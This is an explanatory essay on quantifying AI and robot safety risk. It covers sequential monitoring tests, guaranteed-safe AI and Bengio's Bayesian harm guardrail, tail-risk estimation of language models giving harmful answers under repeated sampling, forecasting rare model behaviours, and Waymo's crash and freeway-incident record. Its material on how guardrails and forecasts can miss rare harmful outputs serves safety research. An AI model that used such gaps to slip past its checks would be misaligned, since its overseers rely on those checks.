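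Treating a limit as certain also distorts a planner's other conclusions. Suppose the robot's bumper registers a collision at a corner, which happens only if the speed limit is wrong (probability 1 in 1,000) or the bumper's sensor is faulty (1 in 10,000). A planner that allows for both possibilities will be 91% confident that the limit is wrong, but one that treats the limit as certain will be 100% confident that the sensor is faulty. If it then ignores the sensor, it disables a safeguard in response to evidence that the limit is probably wrong.

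### Certain for now

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that people can be certain of something and still be prepared to give it up later. In *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), he described the claims a person fully accepts as a standard for deciding what is seriously possible. While she accepts a claim, she gives it probability 1 and ignores the possibility that it is false.

The proof above doesn't rule this out, because it concerns learning something new. Giving up a claim is a separate step, which Levi called contraction. He thought a person could have two kinds of reason for it. An observation may contradict what she accepts, so she has to give something up. Or somebody may propose a theory that deserves a fair hearing but that her accepted claims rule out, so she suspends those claims to avoid assuming that the theory is false. She then needs new probabilities. Levi held that people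 should have a standing rule that gives suitable probabilities for any set of accepted claims, so she can apply it to the smaller set.

It is less clear why someone who is certain would look for contrary evidence. She sees no chance of finding any that is genuine, so monitoring seems a waste of money. This is the insurance problem again, in which a team that treats a stopping distance as certain sees no value in a second sensor. Levi's account seems to suit an organization better than a single reasoner, because the planner can treat a limit as certain while someone else remembers that it could be wrong.

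In practice, the designers keep each limit's original probability, with the data and assumptions behind it, so that they can return to it if the limit comes into question. They monitor the assumptions while the robot works. They also decide in advance what will make them reassess the limit and what the robot will do in the meantime, such as slowing to walking pace. The record for one speed limit might look like this:

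| Assumption | What the team monitors | What reopens the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The floor grips as well as in the test drives | Wheel slip | More slip than in any test drive |
| No load is heavier than 80 kg | The robot's scale | A heavier load |
| The robot breaks the limit's safety margin on at most 0.1% of trips | A running score of breaches | A score of 100 |

Choosing the triggers beforehand matters because people can nearly always explain away a single surprise. If the team waits until the robot has scraped a shelf, somebody will point out that the shelf was sticking out that day. Triggers based on assumptions can also give a warning before anything goes wrong, since the floor may become slippery weeks before the robot first hits something.

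Researchers are developing ways to automate some of this. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a way to update confidence while a system is running. Subjective logic represents how much evidence supports a claim, how much counts against it and how much uncertainty remains. *CUBICS* (2026) combines it with separate failure probabilities for different situations. For a warehouse robot, this would prevent 10,000 failure-free trips on dry floors from increasing confidence in its behaviour on wet ones.

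### Checking after every trip

The last row of the table needs a test that allows for repeated looks at the data. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the team looks once. If the team looks ten times as the data accumulate, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19% for typical measurements, and if the team keeps looking forever, a false alarm is almost certain.

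A sequential test lets the team check the results after every trip. It compares the claim that the breach rate is at most 0.1% with a specific alternative, such as a rate of 1%. The score starts at 1.

- After a trip with a breach, multiply the score by 0.01/0.001, which is 10.
- After a clean trip, multiply it by 0.99/0.999, which is about 0.991.

If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the average multiplier is 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × (0.99/0.999), which is 1. The score is then like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with $1. If she had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, she could stop when she got there and end up with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. So the score has at most a 1% chance of *ever* reaching 100, however often anybody checks it. Jean Ville proved this result in 1939. If the true rate is lower than 0.1%, the game is unfavourable and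 the chance is lower still.

With this rule, three breaches with at most 254 clean trips among them would reopen the limit from the start. The trips don't have to be independent, as long as the chance of a breach on each trip is at most 0.1% given everything that happened before it.

The drawback is that the score falls with every clean trip. After 1,000 clean trips, it is about 0.0001, and it would take six breaches in quick succession to reach 100. The test would therefore be slow to detect a change in the floor. The team can fix this by starting a new score every month. Each score has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the team should expect no more than one false alarm in about eight years. That seems acceptable, since a false alarm only slows the robot down while somebody investigates.

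The test is much less useful for rare disasters such as serious injuries, because nobody should wait for three of them to happen. The team has to count something that happens earlier and more often, such as the robot passing close to people, and assume that close passes are a good predictor of injuries.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Two AI safety proposals handle uncertain models differently. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues call for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Such a system would need three components.

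- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may be a probability, for example that the robot has less than a one-in-a-million chance of hitting anybody on a trip. That probability always assumes the world model is right, so in Ord and colleagues' terms it is the risk *if the argument is sound*. If the world model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously wrong, and the robot would then have a 1 in 100 chance of hitting somebody, the overall risk is about 11 in a million.

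Dalrymple and colleagues know that the world model is a weak point. They discuss models that include uncertainty about their own accuracy, and different levels of assurance that a world model could offer. Every safety test depends on assumptions about the world, and critics can examine and dispute an explicit model more easily than a vague belief that the tests were realistic.

Still, Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 objection to proofs is stronger for general-purpose AI. They thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for software that deals with small, well-understood problems. A general-purpose AI system deals with people, companies and computer networks, which nobody knows how to describe in equations. Specifying what the system should do is just as difficult. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones's warning that mathematics can show that a program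 meets its specification, but not that the specification is useful.

The verifier has become a smaller obstacle since the proposal appeared. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. But a person still had to check that the formal statement expressed the intended result. Szeider found that it did, though with a slightly weaker bound than in OpenAI's paper. He was comparing two precise mathematical statements, whereas someone checking the warehouse's world model would have to compare equations with real floors, forklifts and tired workers. Proofs that take less work to produce don't make that comparison easier.

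### The worst plausible hypothesis

Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on the guaranteed-safe proposal, wrote *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) with other colleagues. The paper proposes keeping many hypotheses about the world, rather than trusting one world model, and updating the probability of each with the evidence. Before an AI system acts, a guardrail calculates an upper bound on how harmful the action might be under the hypotheses that remain plausible, and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

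Suppose the robot wants to take a corner at full speed, and there are three hypotheses about the floor.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Chance of harm at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Dry tiles | 95% | 1 in a million |
| Fresh polish | 4% | 1 in 10,000 |
| An oil leak | 1% | 1 in 10 |

A planner that treats the most likely hypothesis as certain estimates the risk at 1 in 1,000,000. Averaging over all three hypotheses gives about 1 in 1,000. A guardrail that uses the worst plausible hypothesis gives 1 in 10. If the maximum allowed risk is 1%, only the guardrail slows the robot down.

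The guardrail can't consider every hypothesis, however improbable, because one of them would always predict disaster. Bengio and colleagues decide which to keep using the same mathematics as the sequential test. If the true hypothesis is on the list, its probability has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its starting value. So if it started with at least 1%, a guardrail that keeps every hypothesis with a probability above 1 in 10,000 has at least a 99% chance of always including the true one. Whenever the true hypothesis is included, the real risk can't exceed the guardrail's bound. The proof doesn't require the observations to be independent, which matters for a system whose actions affect its later observations.

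This is much safer than promotion, because a hypothesis the guardrail has dropped can return if new evidence raises its probability. But the method can be extremely cautious. A hypothesis with a probability of 1 in 5,000 could stop the robot all day, as happened to the planners that tried to satisfy every constraint consistent with their demonstrations. The designers can drop hypotheses sooner, but that raises the chance of dropping the true one.

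The guarantee also fails if the true hypothesis is not among those considered. Lord Kelvin could have weighed a hundred hypotheses about how the Earth cools, and none would have included radioactivity. Considering a very broad set of hypotheses would help, but their exact probabilities are far too hard to calculate. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate them, and its estimates could be wrong in the unusual situations where the guardrail matters most.

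Bengio continued in this direction in 2025 by founding LawZero, a non-profit that is developing a system he calls Scientist AI, which is meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail for AI agents. Its estimates of harm would be learned from data, so anyone who took "this action is safe" as a fact would again be treating a learned constraint as certain.

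## How does the risk grow with every use, copy and version?

A company that is satisfied with one warehouse robot will probably build more, run them for years and keep updating their software. All of this adds risk, but the two chances of error in a statistical certificate grow for different reasons. The violation rate ε applies again on every trip a robot makes. The certificate failure chance δ comes from drawing the test sample, which happens once per certificate. It stays the same however many robots rely on that certificate, and it arises again only when the company certifies something new.

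| What the company adds | Effect through ε | Effect through δ |
|---|---|---|
| Another trip | One more chance of a violation | None |
| Another robot with the same software | One more chance on each of its trips | None |
| Another version with its own certificate | The new version's ε applies to each trip | One more chance of a false certificate |

Suppose 1,000 robots make 10,000 trips each and ε is one in a million. That is 10 million trips, so the company should expect 10 violations if the true rate is as high as the certificate allows. At that rate, the chance of no violations is about 1 in 22,000. If the company also releases 50 versions in that time and certifies each with a δ of 0.1%, the chance that at least one certificate is false is up to 5%. Versions that fail their test raise this limit too, because each of them might have passed by luck.

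The second figure grows quickly if every version has 200 separately certified limits. The company then issues 10,000 certificates, and up to 10 of them will be false on average. To keep the chance of even one false certificate within 1%, it needs a δ of one in a million for each, which takes about twice as many clean trials as a δ of 0.1%. (If it doesn't know how many versions there will be, it can use the shrinking shares that cover an endless series of episodes.)

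A manager who hears that ε is one in a million per trip may mistake it for the chance that a robot will ever break its limit. Over 10,000 trips, that chance is about 1%, roughly 10,000 times higher.

### The same mistake in every robot

If a certificate is false, every robot that relies on it is unsafe in the same way. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the fleet's certificate is false, and that if it is false, the robots break the limit on one trip in 1,000. The expected number of violations over the 10 million trips is 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 10,000, or about 20, but the company will almost certainly see either about 10 violations or about 10,000.

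In another hypothetical case, each robot learned its limits in its own warehouse and has its own certificate, and each certificate has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being false.

| | One shared certificate | 1,000 independent certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one is false | 0.1% | 63% |
| Robots affected by each false certificate | 1,000 | 1 |
| Expected violations | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of thousands of violations | 0.1% | Practically zero |

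An insurer who looked only at the average would charge both companies the same premium, even though the second company's claims would be fairly predictable and the first company's could bankrupt the insurer.

Releasing a new version to a few robots first reduces this danger. If each robot makes 10 trips a day and the certificate is false, the full fleet will break the limit about 10 times a day. If the company needs two days to withdraw the version, about 20 more violations will follow the first. With only 10 robots running it, the company should expect 0.2 more. The first violation comes after 1,000 trips on average in either case, but 10 robots take 10 days to make that many. To have a 95% chance of seeing a violation before the general release, the company would have to wait 30 days.

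### When some failure is almost certain

If each use fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a failure chance of one in a million, this gives the following figures.

| Uses | *n* × *p* | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
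| 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically 100% |

The middle column gives the expected number of failures, *np*, whether or not the failures are independent. It is also the union bound on the probability of at least one failure, but that bound stops being informative at a million uses.

The average number of harmful answers is easily confused with the chance of at least one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. They put the chance of at least one harmful answer at roughly *np*, which is 1. The model would average one harmful answer a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, so more than a third of days would have none.

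At a billion queries a day, the developer should expect 1,000 failures a day, and almost always between 900 and 1,100 if they are independent, so it has to plan for their number and severity. If 999 of them are rude replies and one is dangerous medical advice that somebody follows, the developer can handle the rude replies as complaints, but it needs a much stricter limit on how often the dangerous advice occurs. To expect at most one such case a year, it would need a rate of about 1 in 365 billion, and certifying that by sampling alone would take over a trillion queries with no such case. Safeguards that reduce the harm after a bad answer seem more realistic.

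As with the cracked bolt, a user can reasonably rely on the next answer even though the developer can't rely on every answer the model gives that day.

### The same question 10,000 times

Real queries differ in their chance of failure. If query *i* fails with probability *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one failure is one minus the product of all the (1 − *pᵢ*). Most of this risk can come from a few high-risk queries or from many slightly risky ones. If each of 90,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 59%.

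Angell and colleagues measured how much a single test of each query can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. For each request, they first took the model's most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 random answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully in the first test. With 10,000 answers, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Olmo-3-7B's rate rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. In real use, a model may answer the same request 10,000 times because 10,000 different users each ask it once.

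Drawing so many answers takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues therefore alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for how much more likely the change made each answer. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift a query's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is little help in predicting the risk of another.

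### Forecasting the worst query

A developer also wants to know about queries nobody has tried yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to use a much smaller test to estimate how bad the worst of many future queries will be.

1. For each test query, measure the chance *p* that the model shows the unwanted behaviour, even if it has not yet done so.
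2. Take the ten queries with the highest chances and convert each chance to a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
3. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of how rare they are among the test queries.
4. Extend the line to the rarity of interest, such as one query in 90,000.

Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line, because the highest values in many kinds of data follow one of a few patterns. A straight line means that ln(1/*p*) shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. In the invented example below, it shrinks by a third each time.

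| Number of queries | Highest chance of failure among them | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | about 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Testing might falsely reassure a developer. Even if no query in testing failed more than once in 10,000 attempts, the trend suggests that a million queries would include one that fails about once in 15 attempts.

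Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, all now old. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true figure for a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The average error across all sizes was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten.

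The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a model that it should hold back.

The forecasts also assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that people may find new uses for it. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, because they needed to check the answers. Extending the forecasts to billions of queries assumes that the pattern holds far beyond the range they checked.

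### Queries that the test never included

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a case where the forecasts fail badly. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and estimated the chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest chance for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

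One cause of such failures is a rare type of prompt that the test doesn't include. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to obey a harmful request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while 10 billion prompts in deployment will contain about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. A better line wouldn't help if behaviour on ordinary prompts reveals little about behaviour on the rare ones.

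Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large mock deployment, use the test to forecast the worst scores in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They allow only adjustments that lower a score, so that the model can't become more predictable by becoming worse. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version typically cut the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.3. The training presumably helps only with types of input that the large set contains, so the developer still has to think of those types or find them.

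Other work has improved the measurements that go into a forecast. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for individual queries to predict the risk of unseen ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a different way to measure very small probabilities and suggests using the results in the forecasts. OpenAI has tried simulating deployment with realistic prompts, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), this becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough. All of these methods still need test queries that resemble the real ones.

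### How many miles would be enough?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule for clean trials, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

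That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have a good chance of showing that the cars were safer. For a 5% improvement, it would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to support the corresponding claim about injuries.

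Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That almost equals Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but Waymo drove most of its miles with passengers, after deciding that the cars were safe enough. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets, or 3 crashes instead of an expected 58. It doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a reliable comparison. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, even cars with half the human death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles for one.

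TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports an independent study of about 50 million miles that also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers on city streets, but the company's crash comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven much less.

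### Eleven closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company paused freeway rides nationwide after its cars drove into construction zones in May 2026. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but cars entered construction zones again, and one tried to get around police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

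Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. That is one incident every three or four days, but only one in about 260,000 rides if the fleet was giving about half a million rides a week. A person taking two rides a day would need about 350 years to take that many, so a test with a few cars could easily have missed the problem.

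Waymo then issued two recalls, one for the closed lanes and one because cars failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Each appears to have covered the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. A software fault is in every copy, whereas a mechanical defect may affect only the cars from one factory. A software repair can also reach every copy at once, and Waymo had fixed one of the two faults before it filed the recall. The other still had no permanent fix at the end of November.

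The eleven incidents injured nobody, so including them doesn't make the crash record look any worse. But at that pace there would be about 100 a year. If one in 100 ended with a car hitting a construction worker, about one worker would be injured each year, or about ten with a fleet ten times as large. Nobody knows whether one in 100 is the right figure. The regulators did not wait to find out, which seems sensible because the fault had returned after an attempt to fix it.

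### What old miles say about new software

Many different versions of Waymo's software drove the 271 million miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions, because the technology may have changed since Waymo recorded many of those miles.

A new version takes a long time to build its own record. Human drivers on the same streets would have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than they are, a version would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash, which would take nearly five weeks for a fleet that drives three million miles a week. To show that it is as good as Waymo's whole record, it would need another 271 million miles. If Waymo updated its software every month, no version would be in use long enough to show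 even that it is no worse than human drivers.

Combining data from all versions gives a more precise average but can hide a bad version. Suppose the older versions had 3 serious crashes in 260 million miles, and a new version has 4 in its first 10 million, about twice the human rate. The combined rate is 7 in 270 million, still 88% below the human rate.

Waymo defends combining crash data from different versions. Its fleet has grown so fast that recent versions account for most of the miles, and splitting the data would leave too few crashes for each version to compare. Waymo uses a separate set of tests and a safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and treats the crash record as a later check on whether this process works.

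That is a reasonable use of old miles, but it changes what counts as a trial. In judging whether the company's process produces safe versions, each version is one trial, however far it drove. By the earlier rule for a record of past successes, 20 safe versions in a row would justify about 95% confidence that the next one is safe. The process has already failed at least once on closed freeway lanes, since the changes after May didn't solve the problem.

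Engineers disagree about how much evidence should carry over from one version to the next. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests of the same version of the software, though it notes that frequent updates may make enough testing infeasible. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that calculations like Kalra and Paddock's suit a vehicle that doesn't change and conditions that stay statistically the same. If this were applied strictly, every update would make the earlier driving record unusable, although most updates probably leave most of the driving unchanged.

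Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use conservative Bayesian inference to look for a position in between. Their example is a driverless car that has worked in a city through the winter and will now work there in summer. The assessors are 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one situation in 10,000. They are also 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult situations make up 9% of the total in summer and 14% in winter.

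After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessors can be 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free situations from earlier winter driving raises this to 89.9%, only about as much as 120 more summer situations would. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

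The example changes only the season. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, and 90% confidence that the new situation is no worse may be harder to justify for an update. Weather records can show that summer has fewer wet roads, but an update that keeps cars out of construction zones might also make them brake for harmless traffic cones.

Suppose the company with 50 versions of its robot software certifies only the first to save money, and carries that certificate over to each later version. If each of the 49 updates has a 1% chance of making the certificate false, the chance that at least one does is up to 49%, or 39% if the updates are independent. Certifying every version afresh kept the chance of at least one false certificate to 5%.
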